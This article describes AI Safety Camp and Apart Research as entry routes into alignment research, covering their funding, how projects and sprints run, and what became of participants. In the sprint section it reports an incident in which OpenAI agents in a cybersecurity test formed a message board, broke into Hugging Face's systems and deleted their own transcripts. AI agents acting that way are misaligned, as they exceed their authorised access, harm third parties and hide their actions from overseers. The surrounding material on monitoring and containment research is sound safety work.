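# AI Safety Camp and Apart Research sprints as entry routes into alignment research

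## What the two programmes are, who runs them and who pays

AI Safety Camp (AISC) and Apart Research are non-profit organisations that let people try alignment research before they commit to it. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. AISC runs part-time online research teams that last about three months. Apart runs weekend research hackathons, which it calls sprints, and gives a few participants longer support afterwards. Participants in either programme don't have to move, quit a job or already know a researcher in the field.

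That matters because alignment research is hard to try alone. People mostly learn research by working with somebody experienced, who can tell them early that an experiment doesn't test what they think it tests. The field has few such people, and the programmes that offer their time reject most applicants. Selective full-time programmes accept around 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20%, according to cleverhack's directory *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which takes its estimates from a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The AI company Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants to its Fellows Program.

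MATS, the usual point of comparison, is a selective programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors for ten to twelve weeks of full-time work, largely in person in Berkeley or London. For autumn 2026, MATS Research offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing, plus office space, housing and meals. The cash and computing alone come to roughly $30,000 per fellow over ten weeks. Remmelt Ellen's fundraiser on the donation site Manifund, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, raised $45,115 towards an entire edition of AISC.

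On a budget of that size, a programme has to be low-touch, meaning that each participant gets little time from experienced researchers. A running club with one coach and sixty members is also low-touch. If a member finishes a marathon after joining the club, she might have finished anyway, perhaps because she was already running four times a week when she joined. The club's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to her and what would have happened without the club, and nobody can observe the latter.

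Nearly every claim about the effects of AISC and Apart leaves open what participants would have done without them. Several alumni have told AISC's organisers that the camp was how they got started, but they might have started some other way. Ariel Gil, whose work at the AI Standards Lab began as an AISC project, wrote in a testimonial for the 2025 fundraiser that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later. This is a supporter's guess, but it is more useful than the other accounts because it estimates how much difference the camp made.

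### AI Safety Camp

AISC began in 2018. Ellen calls Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, the initiator of the first camp and himself at best a co-founder. The early camps met in person, the third of them in a Spanish hotel. Judging by posts collected on the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, organisers were still taking applications for a camp in Toronto in January 2020. When COVID struck, they hurriedly moved the fourth camp online.

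Ellen considers those two editions, AISC 3 and AISC 4, the worst the camp has run. One was in person and the other virtual, and both had very little money, so his ranking is weak evidence about which format works better. Running the camp online is cheaper, since there are no venues or flights to pay for, and it lets participants fit the work around a degree or a day job in their own time zone. In late 2023 the organisers were still considering a return to in-person camps if they found enough money. AI Safety Camp ran its eleventh edition online, from January to April 2026.

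The camp also got much bigger. In December 2023, the organisers counted 251 participants across its first eight editions. The ninth alone, in early 2024, had about 150. For the tenth, Ellen reported 405 applications for 32 projects.

Linsefors stepped back from organising before AISC 11, stayed on as an adviser, and has since returned to research. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, now coordinates the conceptual and technical projects, and Ellen coordinates those that aim to stop or pause AI development. AI Safety Camp told donors that for AISC 11 Kralisch assessed 31 proposals and accepted 19, and that the number of stop/pause projects doubled to 10. In the two previous years there had been about five stop/pause projects and roughly five times as many others, so stop/pause projects have grown from about a sixth of the programme to about a third.

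This is an unusual pair of aims for one training programme. Kralisch's side helps people work on making AI systems safe. Ellen worries about projects that assume large machine-learning systems can be made safe, because AI companies could use the results to make dangerous products look safe. He told a prospective donor that some alumni had gone on to OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this would be a reason not to give. The organisers' list of alumni jobs includes the OpenAI position, with a note underneath that they consider such positions net negative. Donors who want more alignment researchers at the leading labs and donors who want the labs to stop can each find reasons to support AISC and reasons to object to it.

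### How AISC has paid for itself

By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, AISC had received $600,000 from three grantmakers. The Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $290,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is part of Effective Altruism Funds, gave $180,000 but later declined to support the camp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has also supported Apart, gave $130,000. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, AISC's organisers set aside $255,000 in case the exchange's bankruptcy estate demanded the grants back.

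In June 2023 AI Safety Camp froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator left. That year its write-up of the AISC 8 teams asked readers to fund organisers who had frozen their pay. Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp had $99,000 left from SFF, but SFF had earmarked it for participant stipends, so the camp could not use it to pay the organisers.

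Under the organisers' budgets from December 2023, $58,000 would let two organisers work for four months and do the minimum to get teams started. They could not support teams continuously during their projects or evaluate the camp afterwards. With $313,000, three organisers could work for six months, and most of the remaining money would go on stipends. AISC gives teams little support partly by design, since the organisers chose not to compete with other programmes for mentors' time, but the smaller budget also reduced the support the organisers could give themselves.

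On 24 January 2024 Ellen published a post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp", but by the end of April the organisers had announced a tenth edition. Ellen agreed with a reader that they had raised only enough for the budget version, and said even that was a stretch. He later put the income for that edition at $65,500 from donors on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF speculation grants, which are small early grants outside SFF's main round. The Manifund campaign survived because the site's staff extended its deadline by two weeks.

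Ellen has been fairly candid about why AISC, though well known, had trouble raising money. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, ran grant programmes for university courses and for people it judged highly talented, but AISC is not a university course and does not select heavily on talent. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy turned down a short application from AISC to replace the FTX money. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI labs, and he conceded that this had not helped. An evaluator who had assessed the camp for both SFF and the LTFF told the organisers that most of their projects did not much interest him. SFF's feedback on the tenth edition was warmer, but around 100 projects were competing for its money, and it made no main grant to AISC.

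The fundraiser for AISC 11 opened in December 2024, with a price for each version of the programme. In January Ellen promoted it with a post saying that the organisers did not want to announce a possible last camp again. Ellen set out the options:

| Amount raised | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full edition; support for 10 projects |
| $40,000 | A full edition with 25 projects and two organisers |
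| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Stipends, and 40 projects |

AI Safety Camp raised $45,115, just over its second funding threshold of $40,000. Together with about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, $40,000 was enough to pay Kralisch and Ellen $30,500 each. When the camp invited people to lead AISC 11 projects, it told them that it had no money for stipends, and that any grant that arrived would go only to participants in low-income countries.

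In the comments under the fundraiser, Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, explained why he was giving $1,000 and not more. He disliked the stop/pause work, could not tell why other funders were staying away, and noticed that Linsefors was leaving. He suspected a vicious cycle in which organisers leave for lack of money and their departure discourages funders. Ellen replied that unstable funding had itself made editions worse, because organisers cannot plan the next camp without knowing whether there will be one.

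Another commenter on AI Safety Camp's funding case on the EA Forum had heard that the camp's scope was far too broad, and suggested letting donors fund technical research without funding advocacy, or the reverse. The organisers were reluctant because they spent more than half their time on logistics that served every team, and they feared that separate funds would set people against each other. Later in 2025, they let anyone giving at least $5,000 choose an area to fund, and two donors soon put $15,000 into stop/pause projects.

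That appeal included the best news AISC had had from a large funder in some time, an offer from SFF to match donations one for one, up to $110,000. The organisers called this a sign of SFF's confidence, but it is a weaker sign than a grant of the same size because it depended on other people giving first. The first $20,000 came in during the 2025 drive. For AISC 12, the camp advertised $90,000 of matching, open until 31 March 2026, and a later version of the same appeal, which it posted on the EA Forum, gave the remaining amount as $50,000. If this was one continuous offer, as seems likely from the figures, donors had used about $60,000 of it by then. Donations were slow to arrive, and in late January Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* had no pledges on Manifund towards its $90,000 goal.

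The organisers wanted $126,000 for basic operations, about three times the cost of a full AISC 11. This included up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. If they raised $180,000, they would look for another organiser. They also promised to examine the assumptions behind project proposals more rigorously.

AISC is still running as of late 2026. According to cleverhack's listing of 4 November, applications to join teams were due to open on 13 November and close on 29 November. The listing gives no edition number, but this would be the twelfth camp if it directly follows AISC 11.

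### Apart Research

Esben Kran founded Apart Research in 2022, and it held its first hackathon that November under the name Alignment Jam. In a 2023 funding request, Apart reported that 13 hackathons had drawn more than 900 participants, who submitted 168 projects from more than 30 locations.

Local hosts made this possible by supplying a room and some participants, while Apart supplied the research questions, speakers and judging. Renan Araujo ran one such event in April 2023, with about 30 people, for Condor Camp, a project that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian university students. He wrote that preparing the intellectual side of a hackathon without help would have been too much work for his team. One set of talks and judges serves every site, which makes an extra site cheap and spreads experienced people's time very thinly.

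The 2023 request was for $50,000 to run five hackathons over six months. Of this, $35,000 was for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes, and the rest for marketing, software, computing and travel. Apart already had a speculation grant from SFF. Kran later reported that partner institutions had paid for some of the hackathons in full and that the Manifund money had filled gaps in the others. Apart could seek sponsors for individual sprints because each has a single theme and lasts a weekend. AISC mostly lacked this option, since a camp edition includes some thirty projects and no sponsor is likely to want to fund them all. Apart still had to raise money, and in 2025 it also appealed to the public for funds to keep its programmes going.

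Apart began as a hackathon organiser that published some of the results, and it is now at least as much a research group. Kran has moved to the board, and the chief executive is Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, who previously did robotics research and founded a consultancy that helped effective altruism organisations with technology and data. By October 2026, according to Apart Research's *About* page, Apart had a research division that studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI and builds tests for it. Four of the eight staff listed there have research roles, two as scientists and two as evaluations engineers. One person coordinates the sprints and another leads the fellowship.

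By its own totals from October 2026, Apart has run more than 50 sprints, with over 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects. The participant count may include the same person several times. More than 100 researchers have been through the Apart Fellowship, its longer programme of support. That is about one fellow for every 87 sprint participants, so nearly everyone who comes to Apart does only the weekend sprints.

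Apart Research scheduled a sprint on swarms of AI agents for 6–8 November 2026 and an online one, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), for 11–13 December. The December sprint is about how to tell rogue AI agents from ones that a human is steering.

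## How a camp project and a sprint run, step by step

An AISC project begins with one person's plan, and a team forms around it. AISC makes its selections before the work starts. Apart sprints have a set topic and date and are open to anyone, and Apart picks the teams whose reports look promising afterward.

### An AISC project

Proposals to lead a project at AISC 11 were due by 28 September 2025. AI Safety Camp required leads of research projects to have some research experience. One year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier training programme, including the camp itself, was enough. Leads of stop/pause projects needed a record in the kind of work they were proposing, or a solid plan to recruit teammates who had one. Leads could borrow an idea if they cited its source. They also had to put in at least ten hours a week, so a professor could not lend their name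 to a project and leave all the work to the team.

AI Safety Camp gives leads a template for the proposal and tells them to write it for potential team members. Leads explain how the project would reduce risk if it worked, what the first step is, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They also describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project, which is sensible because a part-time team that falls behind in February needs a smaller version it can still finish by April.

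The organisers guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the project then helped the lead improve the plan, mostly by commenting on the document. The camp also asked former leads and a few other trusted people for feedback. Leads had until 19 October to send a refined plan. The organisers judged only this version, based on its relevance to safety, feasibility, possible harms and the lead's ability to complete it.

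This is AISC's main protection against weak plans, and it is fairly limited. With 31 proposals to assess and three weeks between the two deadlines, Kralisch can't have spent long on any one of them. The organisers later promised more rigorous checks, which may mean they were unhappy with some of the proposals they had accepted.

Joel Christoph's project, which AI Safety Camp announced for AISC 11, is an example of an accepted plan. Governments may one day limit large AI training runs by requiring permits for computing power, which companies could then trade. Christoph objected that most designs for such a market assume perfect monitoring and honest reporting, and he proposed a simulation that assumes neither. In it, AI labs and cloud providers would decide what to train, what to report and whether to obey the rules, knowing that an auditor might check. The team would compare ways of handing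 out permits, such as auctioning them or giving them to existing companies. It would also test rules that let companies save permits for later or that keep the price within a set range. The team would produce code that others could rerun, a short working paper and a checklist for regulators.

A stranger could read this plan and know what joining would involve, and a market simulation doesn't need a lab's computing budget. But the results would depend heavily on the team's assumptions about how companies behave when they expect to get away with cheating, and Christoph had no real market in computing permits to check those assumptions against. A team also can't find out in three months whether any regulator would use the checklist.

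The organisers published the accepted plans on 1 November, a week later than planned, and took applications from team members until 23 November. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the web page for applicants, listed 27 public projects. One would start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. Another would study why probes (simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour) fail on unfamiliar data. A third would design AI agents that try to increase human power instead of pursuing a goal of their own. The organisers told applicants that every project had a plausible route to making AI safer under some reasonable assumptions, and to decide for themselves which ones they believed in. This is honest, but it leaves newcomers to judge a question on which experienced researchers disagree.

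Applicants could apply to particular projects or submit one general application for all of them. Each lead then had until 21 December to pick a team, and their requirements varied widely. Christoph asked for Python, some probability and a grasp of strategic interaction, and he needed somebody who could edit a paper for regulators. Adrians Skapars, who led the project on probes, told applicants they needed almost no background knowledge and that ChatGPT could probably handle the harder code. Jonathan Kallay, who wanted to use consumer pressure to change how AI companies behave, closed his project to rationalists and transhumanists, although the programme recruits on LessWrong.

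Leads could also set rules for using AI tools. Martin Leitgab, whose team would measure which goals language models rank highest, encouraged members to use AI coding tools as long as they disclosed this and delivered tested code.

The teams had an opening weekend on 10–11 January 2026 and then 14 weeks to work, until 19 April. They met weekly and otherwise worked when it suited them. A team normally has three to five people, including the lead, and everyone commits to ten hours a week. A team of four therefore has about 560 hours, as much as one full-time researcher would work in the same period, and some of that time goes to coordination.

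AISC 11 had no stipends, so a team member whose job or exams got busy lost only the project by leaving. If one person in four leaves, the team loses a quarter of its hours and perhaps the only person who could do a particular task. The template warns leads about smaller lapses too: if they ask somebody to schedule the meetings and it doesn't happen, they have to do it themselves. They can't expect much help from the organisers, since the ninth edition had only two for its 159 participants, a figure from AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

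The organisers tentatively scheduled the final presentations for 24–27 April, probably at an online conference. At the 2024 event, each team gave a ten-minute talk on Zoom, and anyone could watch and join the discussions afterwards. AI Safety Camp warned the audience that some projects had changed from their original plans and that a few had been cancelled. The programme had 25 to 30 talks, so a few cancellations seems a decent result for unpaid part-time teams, although a team can give a talk without having finished what it planned.

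The camp has no follow-up stage. Teams can keep going for as long as they like, but they mostly have to find their own money and supervision. The organisers advise people not to commit at the start to anything beyond the official end. AI Safety Camp reported that some projects from the tenth edition led to published papers and others to grants for further research.

### A sprint

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a shared directory and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apart built its November sprint on agent swarms around the incident. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) offered participants four tracks, each on a problem that the incident had exposed: how to contain agents, how groups of them organise themselves, how to give them identities they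 can't shed, and how to oversee a group that can hide its tracks. (Some of the OpenAI agents had worked out how to delete their own transcripts.)

Participants don't have to qualify. The sign-up form has an optional question about experience in AI safety, and "No prior experience" is one of the answers. People can propose a project when they sign up, even if it's only a rough idea. They could join the November sprint online or at the Los Angeles office of AE Studio, a technology company that partnered with Apart on the event. The Los Angeles site had its own presentations, audience vote and $4,000 prize pool, and its teams also competed in the global round. Other sprints have had many more sites. Apart Research counted more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups at the sprint it ran in November 2025 with BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses.

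Participants get two to three days. The timetable for an earlier Apart Research event, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, set aside the first hour and a half, on Friday evening Central European time, for an expert talk and team formation. Teams then had 55.5 hours until the deadline early on Monday. Judging began immediately, and the award ceremony was on Wednesday. The swarm sprint had a later deadline, around noon on Monday London time.

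A weekend is too short to both collect and analyse much data, so existing data helps. For the swarm sprint, Apart pointed teams to a public database of agent transcripts and to reconstructions of the code that the OpenAI agents had used in their attack. Each team had to submit a short abstract and a report as a PDF. Code, slides and a recorded presentation were optional. The submission form included a question about whether the team wanted to publish.

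Judges then score the reports. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams for an April 2026 sprint on AI and biosecurity and had more than 40 judges, so an equal split would leave each judge only a few reports to read, even if several people scored each one. Prizes are modest. The swarm sprint offered $2,000 for first place and $200 for fifth. For the December sprint on rogue agents, Apart Research offered $8,000 in cash and promised a matching amount to anyone who referred a prizewinner.

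Many people who join a sprint probably never hand in a report. According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, an Apart sprint on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, or about seven people per project. Unless the teams were unusually large, a good share of them dropped out or only came to listen. Signing up is free, and participants have no project lead expecting work from them.

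The more serious failure is a good report that nobody follows up. Yashvardhan Sharma, who supported Apart's 2023 funding request, urged it to mentor teams after the event so that the best ideas would not be abandoned. Apart already had a programme for this and has since expanded it, but it takes only a small minority of teams. Apart deliberately drops most teams after each stage so that it can give the rest more support. For nearly all the others, the project ends with the PDF unless they continue on their own.

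### Partners and unsafe projects

Other organisations can commission a sprint on a subject they care about. Apart handles the logistics, and the partner gets ideas and a chance to watch possible recruits at work. METR, which evaluates AI models, used Apart to get hundreds of test tasks written and to look for people to hire. The interpretability company Goodfire had participants try its tools. At the biosecurity sprint, each of the four tracks had its own sponsor, which also supplied mentors and judges. Apart's partner for the December sprint is Abarian, a lab that builds early warning systems for AI agents escaping control. The best teams can expect an invitation to talk to Abarian and Apart about jobs or fellowships.

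For someone who wants to work in the field, that conversation may well be more useful than the prize. A partner's needs can differ from a beginner's, though. Writing test tasks for METR is useful but gives people little practice in choosing a question, which is a large part of research and the part newcomers most need to try.

Participants in open events may also produce something dangerous. AISC rejects proposals for projects that it expects to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Apart has no proposals to reject, so it has to rely on choosing topics beforehand and checking reports afterwards. In 2023, Apart Research told donors that it hosted all sprint projects on its own platform, where it could mark unsafe ones, retract them and discuss next steps with the teams. It had dealt with two major cases by then.

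The precautions for the biosecurity sprint were stricter. The organisers ruled out tracks that involved directly stress-testing biosafety measures, and they planned a session on responsible disclosure. They also planned to review every submission before publication and withhold any code or data that could make misuse easier. Choosing the tracks carefully is probably the most effective precaution, because removing a report from Apart's website doesn't stop participants from posting it elsewhere.

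### From a weekend to a paper

Teams that do well in a sprint have been able to move on to the Studio and then the Apart Fellowship. In May 2026, Apart Research said on its page *A Global AI Safety Research Community* that it usually invited the top 5–20% of sprint projects to the Studio and that about 40% of Studio participants went on to the Fellowship. If whole teams advance at the same rate as participants, 2–8% of sprint projects reach the Fellowship.

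An invited team first has about two weeks to turn its report into a blog post. Apart Research's *Blogpost*, the instructions for this step, tells teams to compare their work with the most similar earlier research, run more samples and measure how uncertain their results are. It also advises against improving the method, because teams are likely to take on more than they can finish. This is good advice, but it means that a badly designed experiment may reach the Studio better written up but otherwise unchanged.

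Teams that get in spend another four or five weeks on a research proposal, which they may also use to apply for funding. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart Research's guide for participants, describes the work as self-driven. Participants fill in a short progress form each week and can book feedback sessions with staff. People can stop after the blog post, and reliable participants whose proposal fails may be invited to join another team.

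The Fellowship lasts 12 to 24 weeks and should end in a peer-reviewed paper with the participants as lead authors. Fellows work at least ten hours a week, and more around deadlines. Apart gives them a research project manager, computing resources and help with grant applications, but by default no stipend. Experts are only lightly involved, so Apart can take on teams without first finding a mentor for each. Most people who reach these programmes already have professional experience. Apart put the median at 4.3 years, and about three-quarters had jobs.

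The Studio may no longer exist as a separate stage. Apart still described it in May 2026, but by December its website listed only sprints, fellowships and Grand Challenges, which are research programmes on hard open problems. According to the pages for the November and December sprints, selected teams go straight to the Fellowship. Apart may have merged the Studio into the Fellowship, since somebody still has to turn a weekend's report into a workable proposal, or it may have dropped the stage.

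While asking for donations in November 2025, Apart gave average costs of about $12,500 for a hackathon with 300 or more people (about $42 a head), $1,000 for a Studio place and $5,000 for a Fellowship place. Because 40% of Studio participants go on to a Fellowship, Apart pays for two and a half Studio places for every fellow, which brings the cost per fellow to about $7,500, excluding the sprints. These figures leave out the computing that partners donate, which Apart valued at more than $5,000 per fellow, and they are also low because participants are unpaid. AISC is cheaper still. Its two organisers' pay for AISC 11 comes to about $2,300 per listed project, or under $600 a person in a team of four.

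Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which an outside expert sets the project and mentors the team for about 16 weeks. In spring 2026, Apart and the non-profit Atlas Computing advertised one on checking that AI-written software does what its users need. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* asked for at least eight hours a week but no specific background. The fellowship was unpaid by default, but applicants who needed a stipend could ask for one. People could apply directly, so this route into Apart's longer programmes doesn't depend on doing well in a weekend sprint.

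| | AISC project | Sprint | Studio | Apart Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 weeks, at least 10 hours a week | One weekend | 2–3 weeks of writing up, then about 5 weeks | 12–24 weeks, at least 10 hours a week |
| Selection | Organisers choose plans, leads choose teams | None | Top 5–20% of sprint projects | About 40% of Studio participants |
| Supervision | The project lead | Brief contact with mentors and judges | Feedback sessions on request | A project manager and some expert advice |
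| Output | Whatever the plan promised, plus a short talk | PDF report | Blog post and research proposal | Paper for peer review |
| Next step | Up to the team | Studio or, by late 2026, the Fellowship | Fellowship | Outside grants or jobs |

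## What happened to participants

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Holton and Yagudin tried to count the people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp. The camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for the study. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni, and critics have disputed how independent the work was. Sam Holton led the investigation independently, though the two directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The study is still the best evidence on either programme's effects, mainly because Arb looked participants up instead of relying only on those who chose to report back.

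### How many people changed career

Arb traced 101 people from AISC 4, 5 and 6, which were all online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published something since. Twenty-one of them had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing after it. Papers from the camp project, or from later work on the same project, did not count. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp. One of them, Fabien Roger, went to the safety lab Redwood Research.

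Removing experienced people is a rough way to find out who needed the camp. The count excludes a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of AISC, but includes a physics student who was about to switch anyway. It also misses people who go into policy and never publish on AI. A policy career like Marcel Mir's may not include any papers. Mir, a law graduate, joined AISC 9 to work on documenting AI training data. His team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, and he later got a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

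Arb also surveyed alumni of every camp and got 24 replies. Four people (five elsewhere in the study) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. Leech, the Arb director, is among those who called it pivotal. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 4 out of 24, or 17%, is probably too high. Holton and Yagudin therefore also calculated the rate assuming the camp converted nobody who didn't reply, which gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. That is probably too low, because if Arb was right about the 8 people from AISC 4–6, they alone are 3.2% of 249.

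The study's overall estimate is a conversion rate of 5–10%, which Holton held with 70% confidence. This is based on only eight people out of 101, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% (own calculation). That interval accounts only for chance, and Arb could also be wrong about why those eight people changed career.

The camp's effect is hard to judge without a comparison group. Everyone at the camp was already interested in AI safety, and the field was growing quickly, so some of the eight would probably have found another way in. Applicants who didn't get a place would be the obvious comparison. The organisers' *Funding case AI Safety Camp* lists 229 team applications for 2022 and about as many in each of the next two years, but Arb didn't trace the unsuccessful applicants. If 4% of them had made the same career change anyway, the camp's effect would be about 4% instead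 of 8%, and each new researcher would cost twice as much.

Even this comparison would probably overstate the camp's effect, because accepted applicants are likely to be stronger to begin with. The camp has also had too few participants. A study would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 4% (own calculation), more than twice as many as took part in the first eight camps.

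Arb's count may also miss much of the camp's effect, because it doesn't measure whether the camp helped people enter the field sooner. JJ Hepburn, who took part in AISC 3, thinks the camp made the move to full-time safety work happen at least 18 months earlier. In a comment under the study, a MATS representative wrote that much of the MATS programme's impact comes from helping people who might have joined the field anyway do so sooner. If AISC works the same way, it could be useful even with a low conversion rate.

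Participants tend to like the camp. Of the 20 people who answered Arb's question about applications, 14 had listed their camp work on one, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or job. AISC also had the highest average usefulness rating of any resource in an earlier survey by Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. Respondents gave it 3.4 out of 4, and those with paid jobs in technical alignment gave it 3.7. AISC didn't commission that survey, which makes it a useful check on Arb's. But Filan surveyed people who were still interested in alignment, so he probably missed those who tried the camp and lost interest.

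### What a new researcher costs

Arb's cost formula divides the camp's annual budget by the number of new researchers it produces:

cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and took budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 from the organisers' proposals. The bottom row below uses the same formula with the 1.6% rate.

| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
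|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (own calculation) | about $38,000 | about $188,000 |

The study's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle estimates. It leaves out $60,000, although that is the estimate for a well-funded camp with a 5% conversion rate. In practice, AISC has been closer to the left-hand column. Organisers' pay for AISC 11 was $61,000, and its 27 listed projects probably had around 100 people in total.

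The conversion rate, however, comes from older and smaller camps. AISC 4 had 32 team members and AISC 9 had 130. Nobody knows whether a camp four times the size, with less support for each team, converts the same share of people. The formula also leaves out the participants' time. At the camp's minimum hours, a hundred people put in 14,000 hours. Even at $10 an hour, that time would be worth $140,000, more than twice what AISC 11 paid its organisers.

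Holton and Yagudin compared their estimates with the LTFF's "upskilling" grants, which support people while they learn to do safety research and average $53,000 a year. They assumed that every grant creates a researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field. This assumption favors the LTFF, but AISC still looked cheaper.

This is a weak comparison because the two sums cover different things. The LTFF figure is mostly the cost of supporting a person for a year. AISC participants also have living expenses while they become researchers, but other sources cover them. One alumnus who commented on the study had left a job, spent four months learning and working on an AISC project, gone through two rounds of MATS and then done about a year of independent research on a grant. AISC paid for only a small part of that. The LTFF has also funded several projects that started at the camp, and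 in those cases the total cost to donors is the sum of the two.

Other assumptions matter just as much. A commenter pointed Arb to a model that measures training programmes in quality-adjusted years of research. Assuming $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, Arb first got 333 research-years per million dollars. Another commenter objected that the model discounts future work by 20% a year and gives engineers much less weight than scientists. Arb's estimate fell to about 75 with those changes, and Arb added that a three-year delay before people start useful work would halve it again. Together, these adjustments would cut the estimate by almost 90% without any change to the conversion rate.

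### The camp's own record

When raising money for AISC 11, Ellen reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that camp projects had later received $1.4 million in grants. These totals don't estimate how much of this would have happened without the camp.

The jobs figure is also hard to reproduce. The fundraiser's itemised list has 29 jobs and one contract, so the figure of 43 presumably includes some of the internships, scholarships or founders also listed. The list includes the OpenAI job that the organisers consider net negative, but omits any positions they don't know about. Ellen traces only three of the 10 organisations to conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab.

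Three projects received about 83% of the grant money. An AISC 8 project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000, an AISC 7 project on whether advanced AI can be made safe at all received $305,000, and an AISC 3 project on modelling cooperation received $240,000. Ellen appears to help lead the AISC 7 project, since his biography on the same page lists $305,000 in grants for work on the same subject. AI Safety Camp reported a total of $613,000 in its fundraiser for the tenth edition, and about three-quarters of the increase since then went to the AISC 8 project.

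Grants are some evidence of a project's quality, because a funder looked at the project and thought it worth continuing. But they also cost money that funders could have spent on other research.

The best-known path from the camp leads to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. At AISC 6, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall studied modularity, the tendency of some networks to divide into parts that work fairly independently. They wrote a series of forum posts, including one proposing ten experiments for other people to run. The LTFF then gave the project $125,000. Bushnaq continued the research for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo, and thinks that getting a job in AI safety would have taken at least a year longer without the camp, and might never have happened.

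Bushnaq is one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. But Arb excluded follow-on work, so the tracking data would not have included any of the research that continued the modularity project. This rule stops the camp from getting credit twice for one project, but it also undercounts the most successful projects.

Ellen later found six alumni at Apollo, including two co-founders. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, was on another AISC 6 team, whose survey became a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, that team's mentor was Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. The camp no longer competes for mentors like Barnes, so Apollo is better evidence for the old format than for the current one.

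AI Standards Lab came out of AISC 8 and works on the technical standards that accompany the EU's AI Act. Ariel Gil, who took part in that edition, believes the standards would be much weaker without the lab. Gil argues that the camp lets volunteers start on a neglected problem before any funder would pay for it, then raise money once they have something to show. The AISC 8 policy project, which is probably the one that became the lab, fits this account. It received one grant of $10,000 and three of around $200,000 each.

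AI Safety Camp has published less about outcomes since then. It reported that the 2025 edition helped some team members move into full-time safety work, but did not say how many. Ellen's January 2026 appeal also mentioned jobs and new organisations but gave no updated totals.

### Apart's record

Apart Research's figures have the same basic problem as AISC's, and Apart also seems to have changed what it counts. It gave the first set of figures below to donors in November 2025 and had the second on its website in October 2026.

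| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 45 | 50+ |
| Sprint participants | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Submissions | 485 research reports | 1,700+ projects |
| Fellows | 105 | 100+ |
| Publications | 22 peer-reviewed papers | 60+ publications in AI safety |
| Placements | 30 | No figure |

The 22 publications are peer-reviewed papers from Apart's fellowship programme, while the 60 may include preprints or papers by Apart's own research staff, so the figures don't show that Apart nearly tripled its publications in a year. The rise in submissions may be partly real, since one sprint in 2026 brought in 216, but "projects" could also be a looser category than "research reports".

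The 30 placements are 0.6% of sprint participants or 29% of fellows, depending on who counts as a candidate for placement. Neither percentage is quite right, because Apart credits at least one placement mainly to a hackathon project. Apart also has little data on people who took part at local sites, so it may have missed some placements.

Apart Research's 2025 list of job placements was fairly broad. It included METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also AI for Animals and the commercial security company HiddenLayer. A separate list covered people who had gone on to other training programmes, including MATS and AISC. AISC's list of alumni jobs includes one at Apart, so the same person could appear in both organisations' records.

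At Apart's average prices, 45 sprints, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would have cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement (own calculation). This looks close to the Arb estimates, but a placement is much easier to produce than a researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field. Most of Apart's longer-term participants already had several years of professional experience, and some would have changed jobs without Apart.

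According to Apart Research, Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of an Apart hackathon project. This is plausible, since METR was using Apart to look for recruits, but METR might have found Jawhar some other way.

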